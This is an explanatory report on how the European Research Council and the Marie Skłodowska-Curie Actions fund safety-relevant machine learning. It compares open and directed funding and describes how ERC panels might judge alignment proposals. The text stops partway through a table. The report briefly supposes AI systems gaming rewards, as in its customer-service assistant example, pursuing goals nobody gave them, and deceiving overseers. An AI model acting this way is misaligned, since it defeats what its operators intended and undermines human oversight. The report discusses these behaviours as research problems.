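# European Research Council and Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants for safety-relevant machine learning

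## How the two grant programmes work and what counts as safety-relevant

The European Research Council (ERC) and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are research funding programmes of the European Union. Both fund work in every field, including machine learning, and let applicants choose their own research questions. This is called investigator-driven, or bottom-up, funding. The opposite is a directed call, a competition in which the funder specifies the problem, and often the expected outcomes, in advance.

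Neither programme has a standing budget for AI safety, but both have funded relevant research because researchers proposed it and reviewers ranked it highly enough.

### The European Research Council

The EU set up the ERC in 2007. It is now part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and has about €16 billion for those seven years, or 17% of the whole programme, according to the European Research Council's *Facts and figures*. Its only selection criterion is scientific excellence, and it works "without predetermined priorities", according to its *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2025* (2026). There are some limits on what it can fund. For example, proposals on nuclear energy go to a separate programme, and every project must have an exclusively civil focus, which rules out research aimed at military uses of AI.

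A Scientific Council of 22 scientists and scholars governs the ERC. It draws up the strategy and the yearly work programme and decides how reviewers evaluate proposals. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then adopts the work programme, and a separate agency handles the contracts. The Commission also appoints the council's members, on the recommendation of an independent committee of six researchers, for four-year terms that are renewable once. In May 2026 it convened a new committee to prepare for the next research programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034 (European Commission, *Top scientists to identify future members of European Research Council's Scientific Council*, 2026). Maria Leptin, a developmental biologist, has chaired the council as ERC President since November 2021. In 2025 the council had one computer scientist, Thomas Henzinger.

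A politician who wanted the ERC to spend more on AI safety would therefore have no obvious way to bring that about, though politicians can still influence what kinds of grant exist. The newest kind, ERC Plus, goes back to a speech that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave on 5 May 2025 about attracting researchers to Europe, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Plus Grant*. ERC Plus grants are also open to any topic.

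Most ERC grants fund a project proposed and led by one person, the principal investigator (PI). The PI applies with a host institution, which may be a university, a research institute or a company. The host must be in an EU country or an associated country (a non-EU state that takes part in Horizon Europe by agreement, such as the UK). The host signs the contract, but the PI can ask to move the grant to a new host. Applicants can be of any nationality and, with few exceptions, can live anywhere when they apply, but they must then spend at least half of their working time in the EU or an associated country.

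The European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026) sets these terms for the five main grants:

| Grant | Who may apply | Maximum sum | Maximum length | Minimum share of PI's working time | Planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Researchers up to 10 years after their doctorate | €1.5 million | 5 years | 50% | 373 grants, €594 million |
| Consolidator | Researchers more than 5 and up to 15 years after their doctorate | €2 million | 5 years | 40% | 296 grants, €618 million |
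| Advanced | Established research leaders | €2.5 million | 5 years | 30% | 311 grants, €798 million |
| ERC Plus | Researchers at any career stage with an outstanding record | €7 million | 7 years | 30% | 30 grants, €210 million |
| Synergy | Groups of two to four PIs | €10 million | 6 years | 30% each | 48 grants, €500 million |

The eligibility windows for Starting and Consolidator Grants are wider from the 2027 round, so a researcher eight years past the doctorate can choose between the two. Up to the 2026 round, applicants had to be two to seven years past the doctorate for a Starting Grant and seven to twelve years for a Consolidator Grant. Parents, people who have been seriously ill and some others get extra time, such as 18 months per child for mothers. A researcher can win each of these two grants only once, and a PI can hold only one main grant at a time.

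The maximum sums include overheads, which hosts receive at a flat rate of 25% of most direct costs. A full Starting Grant therefore leaves about €1.2 million for research, or €240,000 a year. Applicants for a Starting, Consolidator or Advanced Grant can request up to €1 million more for project needs such as major equipment, or up to €2 million more if they are moving to Europe to take up the grant. The limit on extra funding is €4 million for a Synergy Grant, and ERC Plus Grants allow none. The grants fund small teams, with ERC grant holders employing seven people on average. They are too small to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on the scale of the leading companies. ERC projects on such systems will mostly have to study models that others have built.

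ERC Plus Grants are for projects that an ordinary ERC grant could not support, such as an attempt to open a new field. They last at least four years, and a researcher can receive only one in a lifetime. The first call closed on 2 September 2026, so there is no record yet of what the scheme funds. Synergy Grants fund work on problems too large for one team, and one member of the group may work outside Europe. Existing grant holders can also apply for a Proof of Concept Grant of €150,000 for up to 18 months to turn a result into something of commercial or social use.

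In June 2026 the ERC awarded 319 Advanced Grants worth €838 million (European Research Council, *ERC Advanced Grants*, 2026). In September it awarded 421 Starting Grants worth €705 million (European Research Council, *ERC Starting Grants*, 2026). Both rounds covered all fields of research, and fewer than one in ten proposals succeeded in each.

### The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions

The MSCA date from 1996, before the ERC existed, and have €6.6 billion for 2021 to 2027, about two fifths of the ERC's budget. Ricketts (2026), a project officer at the EU agency that runs the MSCA's doctoral networks, says in the presentation *MSCA Doctoral Networks* that the ERC funds frontier research by the best researchers and their teams, while the MSCA give researchers new knowledge and skills through mobility and training. An MSCA project still has to contain good research, but the programme exists to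 develop researchers, and most of its rules concern where they go and how they learn.

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions have €1.25 billion for 2026, including €593 million for Doctoral Networks and €399 million for Postdoctoral Fellowships (*MSCA announce €1.25 billion to support cutting‑edge research*, 2025). These two schemes account for about four fifths of the total.

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' Doctoral Networks fund groups of institutions that jointly train doctoral candidates. Each network needs at least three organisations from three different EU or associated countries, one of them in the EU. Companies and public bodies can join. A network lasts up to four years and employs each candidate for up to three. Both limits rise by a year if the partners award joint degrees. Candidates may not have spent more than twelve months of the three years before recruitment in the country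 of the organisation that hires them.

Most of a network's grant pays for its candidates' living and mobility allowances. At the 2026 rates in Ricketts's presentation, each candidate costs €7,760 a month before family allowances and adjustments for local prices. Of this, €4,960 is living and mobility allowance, €1,600 is for research, training and networking, and €1,200 is for management and overheads. A network can have at most 540 person-months, enough for fifteen candidates for three years each. A network of that size costs about €4.2 million, more than an ordinary Advanced Grant, but only about €860,000 of that is for research, training and networking.

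A postdoctoral fellowship pays one researcher with a doctorate to carry out a project, usually in another country. According to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *Postdoctoral Fellowships*, applicants can have at most eight years of research experience since the doctorate, and the same twelve-month mobility rule applies. A European Fellowship lasts one to two years in an EU or associated country. A Global Fellowship sends a European national or long-term resident elsewhere for one to two years and then requires a year back in Europe. A machine-learning researcher could use a Global Fellowship to spend two years in an American laboratory and bring the methods back to Europe. Either type can end with up to six months in a company or other non-academic organisation in Europe.

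The research side of the programme also has three smaller schemes. Staff Exchanges pay for visits between partner organisations. COFUND adds EU money to doctoral and postdoctoral programmes that institutions run themselves. Choose Europe for Science, which began in 2025, supports employers who offer postdoctoral researchers prospects after the project ends.

The two programmes differ in who chooses the research topic. An ERC investigator chooses it alone and then hires a team. In a Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral network, the consortium chooses the topic and candidates apply for positions in an existing project. A postdoctoral fellow writes the proposal with the future host. The 2026 call for doctoral networks also steers a small amount of funding by topic. Proposals that rank just below the funding line can draw on an extra €30 million if they fit RAISE, an EU initiative for AI in science.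 Experts score these proposals for relevance to RAISE as well as for quality. The RAISE topic covers the use of AI in research and the development of new AI tools, and its description does not include safety.

The British government paid UK winners in the 2021 to 2023 work programmes (*UK Association to Horizon Europe and Copernicus programmes*, 2023). SERI, the Swiss state secretariat for research, paid Swiss-based winners of the ERC's 2021 Starting and Consolidator competitions. A researcher can therefore appear on an ERC list of winners but have no EU contract in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of the projects it funds.

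### The research areas

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even their makers often cannot predict what they will do. Safety-relevant machine learning is research that could help make such systems reliable, understandable, fair or controllable, whether or not the researchers call it safety. It spans several fields that developed separately.

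*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend. If a firm rewards a customer-service assistant for every complaint it closes, the assistant may learn to close complaints without solving them, which is not what the firm intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs a directed funding programme for alignment, describes the task as building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Authors differ on whose intentions should count, which matters when a developer, a user and the public want different things.

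*Robustness* means that a system keeps behaving correctly when someone disturbs its inputs, or when conditions differ from those in training. A car that recognises a stop sign on a clear day should also recognise it under snow or with a sticker on it.

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given set. For a program f that labels images, a typical property is that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by no more than some small amount ε. Testing can only try some of these images, while a proof covers all of them. This property is a form of robustness, so research on verification and research on robustness overlap a good deal. A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. A proof about a car's vision system, for example, would not cover snow unless somebody had defined "snow" as a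 set of inputs.

*Learning theory* is the mathematics of what can be learned from data, how much data and computation this takes, and what guarantees are possible. Suppose the makers of a spam filter finish training it and then test it on 1,000 new emails picked at random. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate in the test differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of emails. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.3%, so the makers can be fairly sure that the test result is within five percentage points of the true rate. The guarantee no longer holds once spammers change their methods, because new emails then come from a different distribution than the test emails. A lot of the theory that matters for safety is about what can still be guaranteed after such a change.

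*Interpretability* means explaining a model's outputs, or the computation inside it, in terms people can check. If a program flags a mole as cancerous, a doctor will want to know whether the program based the result on the mole or on the ruler next to it in the photograph.

*Fairness* research is the study of whether a system treats people or groups unjustly, and how to measure and prevent this. A familiar example is a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men.

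*AI governance* is the study of the laws, institutions and incentives around AI systems. For example, when a school starts to mark essays by computer, somebody has to decide who checks the program beforehand and where a pupil can appeal. Research on *catastrophic risk* deals with harms so large that a society might not recover from them, including a loss of human control over advanced AI. Fire codes follow similar reasoning, requiring builders to plan for a fire that few residents will ever see because it can't be undone.

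### Which projects count

A project counts as safety-relevant if the goal stated in its public summary is a property that safety depends on. Counting only projects that use the words "AI safety" or "alignment" would miss most work on verification and robustness, because researchers in those areas seldom describe their work that way. Counting projects that eventually proved useful for safety would require judging their later influence, which is hard for old grants and impossible for new ones.

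One weakness of this rule is that applicants write their summaries to win money and can easily add a sentence about trustworthy AI. A project therefore counts only if it studies the safety property itself, rather than just listing safety among its expected benefits. For example, a project that uses machine learning to find antibiotics does not count, even if its researchers are careful about errors.

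Grade 1 covers projects that name AI safety or alignment as their aim. Grade 2 covers projects that study a safety property of learning systems, such as robustness or interpretability, but describe their aim by that property's name. Grade 3 covers general theory that may help with safety, provided it concerns what learning systems can do or guarantee. A project that fits two grades is placed in the one nearer to safety. The grades don't measure quality, and a grade 3 theorem may end up doing more for safety than a whole funded network in grade 1.

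The doctoral network alignAI belongs to grade 1. According to *alignAI*, a page of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, the network will train 17 doctoral candidates and centre on aligning large language models with human values, including the question of which values are relevant. It builds on explainability and fairness, which on their own would have put it in grade 2. It uses "alignment" to mean alignment with the values of society, which is broader than following a user's instructions and not necessarily connected with catastrophic risk.

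Control-LM, an ERC project, is in grade 2. Its CORDIS summary, *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, starts from faults such as biased behaviour and confabulation, which are hard to fix because nobody can see how the models produce them. The project aims to uncover the models' internal mechanisms and use them to control the models. The summary lists safety as a benefit alongside efficiency ("safer, more efficient control"), but studying interpretability and control is enough for the project to qualify.

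The boundary of grade 3 is harder to draw. One of the Advanced Grants of June 2026 funds a project to develop mathematical and algorithmic tools for large networks, from transport systems to the internet. The project does not count, although its tools might one day help to analyse interactions among many AI systems. The European Research Council describes its aim as coping with the growing complexity of networks and mentions no property of a learning system. A proof of how errors spread through a network of learning programs would have counted.

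## The arguments for free choice of topic and for directed safety funding

The ERC funded Control-LM because a researcher proposed it, without having called for research on controlling language models. Supporters of free choice of topic trust good researchers to find the important problems, including those in safety. Critics think the safety of advanced AI is too urgent to depend on which proposals happen to arrive.

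### The case for free choice

The ERC's most public dispute over this question was about COVID-19, in spring 2020. Mauro Ferrari, a nanomedicine researcher who had been ERC President for about three months, wanted a special programme against the virus, and the Scientific Council unanimously refused. Ferrari thought a pandemic was the wrong time to "worry excessively" about whether research was bottom-up or top-down, according to Times Higher Education's *ERC president quits after coronavirus row* (2020). He resigned on 7 April, eleven days after all 19 active council members asked him to. They also objected to his outside work and his absence from important meetings.

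The council defended its refusal in the ERC's *Resignation of Mauro Ferrari* (2020). It called researchers' freedom to decide what to work on "a crucial way to generate the best science". It added that more than 50 ERC projects, worth about €100 million in total, were already contributing to the pandemic response.

Maria Leptin, the current president, has made this argument in several speeches. Her main point is that nobody can tell early on which research will matter. *ERC President’s speech 'Investing in knowledge to protect lives'* (Leptin, 2026) includes the example of the gene-editing method CRISPR, which grew out of research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. *ERC President’s speech to European Parliament* (Leptin, 2025) includes another example, the port of Rotterdam's communication system, which is based on quantum cryptography and derives from the work of Stephanie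 Wehner, a computer scientist in Delft. The ERC funded Wehner to study the underlying logic and physics when nobody anticipated this use.

Leptin concludes that funders do harm when they ask for usefulness too early, because they reward safe language and questions that fit existing categories, and miss "the ideas that do not yet have a name". This worry is reasonable for AI in particular. A funder listing AI topics in 2007, when the ERC began, would have been unlikely to include the inner workings of chatbots like ChatGPT, which was released fifteen years later.

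Long grants are supposed to let researchers take risks. Peer reviewers tend to reject projects when they are unsure the work is feasible, but Leptin told the European Parliament in February 2025 that the ERC wants "stuff that's never been done before", according to Science|Business. A researcher with five years of money has time to try again if the first attempt fails. The researcher can also change direction, which is why Leptin wants funders to support people and "not only topics". During the pandemic, the ERC let grant holders adjust their projects to work on COVID-19. In a statement on the EU's next research programme, the ERC (2024) also cited Uğur Şahin, who had ERC funding for research on mRNA vaccines against cancer and repurposed that work for the Pfizer vaccine.

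The last part of the argument is that researchers take up practical problems without being told to. The ERC sorted the 6,707 projects it had funded under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020, by the policy goals they might serve. About a third were relevant to health. Roughly a tenth addressed the digital transition, and half of those focused on AI. Leptin said the analysis "refutes again the view that you have to tell researchers what to do" (reported in Mc Gowran, 2022, *ERC maps out the 6,707 research projects it funded under Horizon 2020*). Supporters of the MSCA make the same argument. *Research community urges the EU to preserve the bottom-up approach*, a summary of a joint statement by European research organisations, reports more than 1,000 ongoing MSCA projects on AI with nearly €1 billion of EU money.

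Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Researchers at the edge of a field see promising questions before officials do.
2. Researchers with long grants and no set topic can take risks and change direction, so they make discoveries that a planned programme would miss.
3. Enough of these researchers turn to urgent practical problems without anyone telling them to.
4. Therefore a funder that wants urgent problems solved should pick the best researchers and let them choose.

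The three premises are empirical, but the claims about foresight and risk are very hard to test because nobody can observe the discoveries that another funding system would have produced. Leptin's examples are successes picked in hindsight. A fair test would also include the freely chosen projects that led nowhere and the directed programmes that worked.

The claim that researchers turn to urgent problems by themselves is easier to check, since anyone can look at what they proposed. The ERC's own count doesn't show whether this is true for AI safety. It gives about 335 projects (half of a tenth of 6,707), but these cover AI of every kind. AI is a popular field that attracts researchers without help, and it remains unclear whether they also choose its less popular parts.

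In *Supporting Excellence*, Leptin also argues from the history of AI. She writes that during the "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, frontier researchers, mostly in public universities and laboratories, kept the field alive and developed many of the techniques that large technology companies now use. The example supports patience well, but it is a rather worrying argument for leaving safety to free choice, because techniques for building powerful systems arrived well before reliable techniques for controlling them.

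Free choice also has a political defence, which doesn't depend on predicting discoveries. Whoever gets to set a funder's priorities may not care about safety. When Jean-Pierre Bourguignon stepped down as head of the ERC in 2021, he warned that research should not be "subordinated only to achieving current EU policies and priorities", according to Science|Business' *Maria Leptin takes up post as head of ERC* (2021). The current priority is economic. In early 2025 Marc Lemaître, the Commission's director general for research, said that "the ERC is not living in a vacuum" and that competitiveness was very high on the list of society's demands, Science|Business reported. The Commission has also proposed setting priorities such as AI for some MSCA calls, as part of an effort to use research funding to boost the economy, according to Science|Business' *Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are not the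 right tool*.

Supporters of AI safety have reason to take this seriously. If the ERC took instructions from politicians, it would probably now fund more research on making European AI competitive, and it isn't obvious that any of the extra money would go to alignment.

### The case for directed funding

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, now a £27 million fund, in July 2025. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and said progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

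The urgency rests on forecasts about future AI systems. UK AISI thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for them. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave a similar reason for its 2025 call for technical safety research. It wrote in its *Request for Proposals* that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that such systems might pursue goals nobody had given them.

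These timescales are hard to reconcile with Leptin's. She credits research done "ten, twenty, thirty years earlier" with protecting lives in a crisis. A funder who accepts the forecast of human-level AI within a decade can't count on having twenty years, and may settle for a mediocre answer if an excellent one would come too late. A funder who expects slower progress has much less reason to give up the benefits of free choice of topic.

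The directed funders also aim to decide quickly. Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest, expected to reply within two weeks and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. The Alignment Project planned to make funding decisions less than four months after its launch, although it announced its first grants only in February 2026.

Whether alignment is also neglected depends a good deal on which work one counts. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in this area, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That is a small sum for a problem that its funders consider existential. But the ERC's 335 or so AI projects under Horizon 2020 would have cost about €660 million at the average grant size, or €95 million a year. If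 a tenth of that went to work that helps with safety, the ERC was spending nearly as much per year as Open Philanthropy did in 2024. The tenth is only an illustration, and the two figures cover different years.

People in the safety community have had this argument among themselves. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources. One commenter took it to argue that safety is less neglected than it seems, because the effective altruism movement's own safety work is small even beside a single academic subfield, and because work on AI capabilities overlaps with short-term safety work, which in turn overlaps with long-term safety work. The commenter accepted the overlaps but doubted that they were large, and would have been surprised if most of the related academic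 fields mattered much for aligning very advanced AI. Grades 2 and 3 of the classification used here cover the kind of work in dispute.

Supporters of directed funding argue that any shortage of alignment researchers won't necessarily correct itself as the problem becomes better known, because academics can't choose topics on importance alone. A contributor to another forum discussion, *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, suggested that academics choose topics that are doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable. A young researcher who thinks alignment is important still needs papers and a salary, and will often be better off staying with their doctoral topic.

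A funder can change some of these conditions, because money makes a topic fundable and can also make it more doable. The Alignment Project offers more cloud computing than most academics can get, and pairs applicants with an AISI researcher who helps them improve the proposal. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for start-up packages for new academic laboratories. Publication is harder for a funder to influence. The person who opened the forum discussion didn't think it was much of an obstacle for technical safety work and blamed a lack of genuine interest instead, while the contributor who listed the five conditions thought interest was among the smaller obstacles. Both gave opinions without measurements.

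Naming the problem may also bring in people who had never thought about it. The UK government's call text, *The Alignment Project*, invites researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI accordingly sorted its research questions by discipline, so that an economist or a learning theorist can quickly find questions written in familiar terms. For example, an economist who studies how firms get honest reports from their employees may not have noticed that a company overseeing a very capable AI system faces a similar problem. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic partner in the project, hopes it will "attract brilliant minds from other fields". Open Philanthropy reported that it had seen many researchers switch into safety over the previous few years and do useful work.

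The argument can be put like this:

1. Alignment research has to make substantial progress before much more capable AI systems are in wide use.
2. The present amount of research falls well short of what this requires.
3. Researchers choose topics partly by what they can fund and publish, so the shortage will not correct itself in time.
4. Money attached to a clearly stated problem brings in capable people who would otherwise have worked on something else.
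5. Therefore funders should reserve money for alignment and say which problems they want solved.

The need for progress by a certain time combines a forecast with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, while the other premises are empirical. The claim about bringing people in seems to me the most important, because a directed call that pays people for what they would have done anyway has achieved little, however urgent the problem. For its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of up to £200,000, AISI asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Making this additionality a condition of the grant is sensible, but applicants have every reason to say that they meet it.

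Leptin's worry about existing categories applies to these calls too. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It starred its favourite topics and set a high bar for some others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. AISI likewise explained that its agenda had so much on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, because its own teams and collaborators had worked on it. But the people who wrote these lists know the research well, and AISI deliberately picked areas it thought the safety community "currently underrates", so the contrast between far-sighted researchers and slow officials doesn't fit these calls very well.

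A more practical weakness is that directed programmes may not be repeated. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the institute's first grants, said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. The project's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. An economist who has just moved into alignment may not know where a second grant would come from. The ERC, by contrast, runs its main competitions every year.

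Offering money also doesn't guarantee good applicants. Coefficient Giving reports in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, which leaves "massive gaps". This could be evidence that the field won't organise itself, or that a funder's wish list isn't enough to attract them. Several of its examples, such as policy advocacy in neglected countries and better security software for AI developers, are in any case not projects that a university researcher would normally propose to the ERC.

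### Mixed positions

Few people on either side want only one kind of funding. Ferrari meant his COVID-19 programme to run alongside the ERC's ordinary grants. The Scientific Council did not object to directed research on the virus and noted that the Commission was already developing programmes for it. They disagreed about whether the ERC should run such a programme itself.

One compromise is open competition within a reserved theme, where the funder names a broad problem and researchers propose their own approaches. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, is an example. It compares the development of the most advanced AI to alchemy, because researchers add data and computing power and hope that desirable properties will emerge. It sets out dozens of questions, from why models learn unintended goals to how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems. Applicants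 need not answer any of these questions exactly, as long as their proposal clearly advances a section's scientific objective. AISI and Open Philanthropy were also open to projects outside their lists, though Open Philanthropy gave priority to projects on its list.

This argument assumes that a funder can recognise an important problem without knowing the solution, and that researchers know better than the funder which solutions are worth trying. If both are true, the funder should reserve the money for the problem and leave the method open. Leptin accepts part of this when she says that "we can identify important problems" but "cannot fully plan discovery". The argument also assumes that researchers use the freedom inside a theme, an empirical claim that needs testing. If applicants study the list of questions and write whatever they think the funder wants, an open theme will produce much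 the same proposals as a narrow call.

Another compromise is to keep both kinds of funding in separate programmes, with free choice for foundational research and directed calls for urgent gaps. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, took this view during the Ferrari dispute. He called the EU's dedicated coronavirus funding "very welcome" and expected the ERC's bottom-up funding to play a huge part as well (Royal Society, 2020). *Statement following the resignation of ERC President Mauro Ferrari* (2020), from Science Europe, an association of research organisations, endorsed the ERC's principles as part of "a variety of different approaches". Leptin said on taking office that anyone who needed top-down fundamental research should use other European programmes, according to Science|Business. Horizon Europe has such programmes, including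 calls on trustworthy AI.

The same position has wide support in the dispute over the MSCA. In June 2026, 17 European research organisations asked for the MSCA to stay bottom-up and for any targeted training to go into dedicated instruments elsewhere in the next research programme, according to UNICA's *MSCA* (2026). An earlier joint statement, CESAER's *No directionality in MSCA*, credited free choice with breakthroughs in areas such as AI, "often well before these areas were politically prioritised". Kurt Deketelaere, secretary general of the League of European Research Universities, rejected the choice between excellence and strategic priorities and argued for investing in the researchers whose work shapes those priorities, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Keep politics out of European early career funding, sector says*.

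Applied to AI safety, the argument for separate programmes would be that the EU should have both an open programme and a directed one. Free choice of topic is well suited to the long, uninterrupted work needed to understand how learning systems work. But it may be too slow to fill some gaps, such as the lack of tests for whether an AI system is deceiving its overseers. A directed programme can fill these gaps without weakening the open one, as long as it has its own budget and rules.

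The last empirical premise, that the directed programme would do no damage, looks weakest. Separate rules are easy to write, but the money comes from the same EU budget. The MSCA success rate had already fallen to 9.6% in a recent round, according to Times Higher Education, and the organisations feared that it would fall further. Charlotte Deane, who heads the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, sees less of a conflict. She described the Alignment Project, which the council's parent body backs, as "bridging the gap between fundamental discovery science and the practical challenges of AI alignment".

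### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions about what grants actually do.

1. Do open panels fund safety proposals fairly? Nothing stops an alignment researcher from applying to the ERC. If panels judge such proposals on their merits, there is less need for reserved money. If reviewers tend to find them speculative, or don't know which field they belong to, the freedom to propose them is worth little.

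2. Does freely chosen work bear on advanced AI? A researcher may prove something about a small image classifier that has no counterpart in a large language model, or may find a principle that holds for both. Defenders of free choice need a reasonable share of the work to carry over.

3. Do the grants train people who do safety research? Leptin's advice to support people makes most sense if the people move to the urgent problem when it appears. Doctoral candidates who learn verification on an MSCA network could later apply it to advanced AI, but they could also go and do something else entirely.

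4. Does directed money yield research that would not otherwise exist? A named call may persuade an economist to work on alignment for the first time. It may also pay an established safety group for a project that another funder would have supported, or lead a researcher to put a new label on old work.

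## How ERC panels judge proposals on safety and alignment

An open competition helps AI safety only if its judges assess safety proposals fairly. The ERC publishes detailed rules on what its panels should look for. It is much harder to find out how panels apply those rules to alignment, because reviewers are not allowed to discuss their decisions and the ERC publishes only the titles of winning proposals.

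### The evaluation step by step

Under the ERC's 2027 work programme, panels judge proposals on excellence alone, mainly by how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is. They also judge whether the principal investigator is creative and has the expertise to carry it out. An ERC guide for Advanced Grant reviewers describes the system's purpose as "to select the best science".

Applicants for a Starting, Consolidator or Advanced Grant first choose one of 28 panels: 11 in the physical sciences and engineering, nine in the life sciences, and eight in the social sciences and humanities. They may name a second panel if the project crosses fields. They may also name up to three people who should not review the proposal, and the ERC can exclude them if it can still evaluate the proposal. Such exclusions could be useful in a field as divided as AI safety, where some senior computer scientists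 have publicly dismissed the risk of losing control over advanced AI.

In the first step, the panel reads up to five pages on the scientific idea and up to four on the applicant's career and results. The reviewers consider whether the research addresses important scientific questions, whether its objectives are ambitious and would advance the field, and whether the approach is convincing. The detailed methods, work plan and budget are in other parts of the proposal, which the panel assesses only in the second step.

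Most people who read an alignment proposal at this stage will be computer scientists from other specialities, because the PE6 panel covers all of computer science. Daniel Rückert, who works on AI for medical images, chaired it for the 2025 Advanced Grants (ERC, 2025). Its past members include Andrei Sabelfeld, a computer-security researcher (ERC, *Panel members*). An applicant who wants to study whether language models hide their goals has five pages to convince people like these that the question is scientific and answerable. The panel can ask outside experts for help, but it ranks the proposals itself.

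Each panel advances up to 44 proposals to the second step. The reviewers then read the whole proposal, including up to seven pages on methods, risks and the work plan, and interview the applicant. They also consider whether the methods suit the goals and whether the applicant has justified the time and money. The interview matters for an unfamiliar topic because it is the applicant's only chance to correct a misunderstanding before the decision.

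After the first step, a proposal gets an A if it is excellent, a B if it is of high quality but not good enough to go further, and a C if its quality is insufficient. Some proposals with an A still miss the interview because they rank too low. After the interview, the only scores are A, which means the panel recommends funding, and B, which means the proposal meets some but not all parts of the excellence criterion. The ERC then funds the A proposals in order of rank until the money runs out.

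A low score also affects when an applicant can reapply. Researchers who got a C in the first step of the 2025 or 2026 rounds, or a B in the first step in 2026, can't apply in 2027. Those who reached the interview and failed can reapply straight away. On 16 April 2026, the ERC announced tighter limits to cope with the growing number of proposals. It withdrew most of them 13 days later, after many researchers objected, but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants (ERC letter, 2026).

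These limits discourage weak proposals, as intended, but they could also discourage unusual ones. A researcher who proposes alignment work risks losing a year or two if reviewers find it speculative. A proposal on a more familiar kind of robustness may seem safer, especially to someone whose job depends on winning a grant soon.

Every proposal a panel recommends goes through an ethics review before the ERC funds it, and some also need a security appraisal. A project that collects people's conversations with a chatbot, for example, must follow privacy and data protection rules. The ERC rejects projects that fail the ethics requirements. But the review comes after the ranking, so a project can't use the review to move up the ranking by promising to make AI safer.

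The process is slow. The deadline for the 2027 Starting Grants was 14 October 2026. Applicants will hear about the first step in May 2027 and the second in late August, and the ERC expects to sign the contracts by 22 December 2027. A decision therefore takes more than ten months and a contract 14, while Open Philanthropy aims to decide in about two months. A plan to explain why chatbots have certain faults is more likely to stay relevant than a plan to investigate the faults of one particular chatbot, which would probably be out of date before the money arrived.

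### What excellence leaves out

ERC reviewers give no credit for social urgency. They must consider whether a project addresses "important scientific questions", and an applicant can argue that alignment raises some. For example, nobody has a good general theory of why a neural network learns one rule from its training data rather than another that fits the data equally well. But saying that a failure could harm millions of people does not show that a project addresses an important scientific question. The ERC does not even require applicants to plan how their results will be used.

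Suppose PE6 can fund one more grant and must choose between an excellent proposal for compressing video and a very good one for detecting deception by AI systems. Under the rules, the panel should fund the video project, however dangerous the reviewers think AI is. A programme directed at AI safety would fund the deception-detection project, since the video project would not be eligible.

This rule affects some types of safety research more than others. Much of this research is interesting as science, and a researcher studying the internal computations of language models loses little by having to leave out the social argument. The rule is a bigger problem for work that is useful but not original. Somebody has to repeat safety tests on each new model, check whether published results hold up, and maintain the datasets that other researchers use. An ERC panel would have trouble calling any of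 this ground-breaking, so directed funding has a clear advantage for such work, even if ERC panels are perfectly fair.

Reviewers also have to find the approach "scientifically convincing", which may be the hardest requirement for research on future AI. An applicant can't test a method on the systems it is meant to control if they would be more capable than any that exist. A sceptical reviewer could reasonably ask what result would show that the method had failed. The applicant could respond by studying the problem on a smaller scale, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, or by proving a theorem. The PE6 panel is familiar with research that has no experiments or immediate applications, and in 2026 it funded projects on proof complexity and on the trade-offs between randomness, time and space in computation. An alignment proposal with precise mathematical questions should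 not seem unusual to this panel.

The applicant's record may be a bigger obstacle. Reviewers must consider whether the PI has the expertise to carry out the project, and applicants can list up to ten research outputs to show how they have advanced their field. A learning theorist who has just become interested in alignment will have a good list, but little of it will be about alignment. Someone who has worked for years in a small safety organisation may have relevant results that few academics have read. Applicants can add a short explanation of why each output matters, which should help in both cases. Still, unlike the Alignment Project, the ERC doesn't make a special effort to bring in newcomers.

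### Choosing a panel for alignment

No ERC panel has alignment or AI safety in its description. Panel PE6 covers "theoretical and experimental computer science, information processing, intelligent systems", and most technical work on alignment fits there. The keyword list on the site of the Association of ERC Grantees divides PE6 into smaller areas. A project on training language models could plausibly go under the keyword for AI, intelligent systems and natural language processing, one on formal verification under formal methods, and one on attacks against models under security and privacy.

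Other parts of the problem belong elsewhere. These are the most natural panels for some typical questions, going by the descriptions in the work programme:

| Research question | Panel | Field |
|---|---|---|
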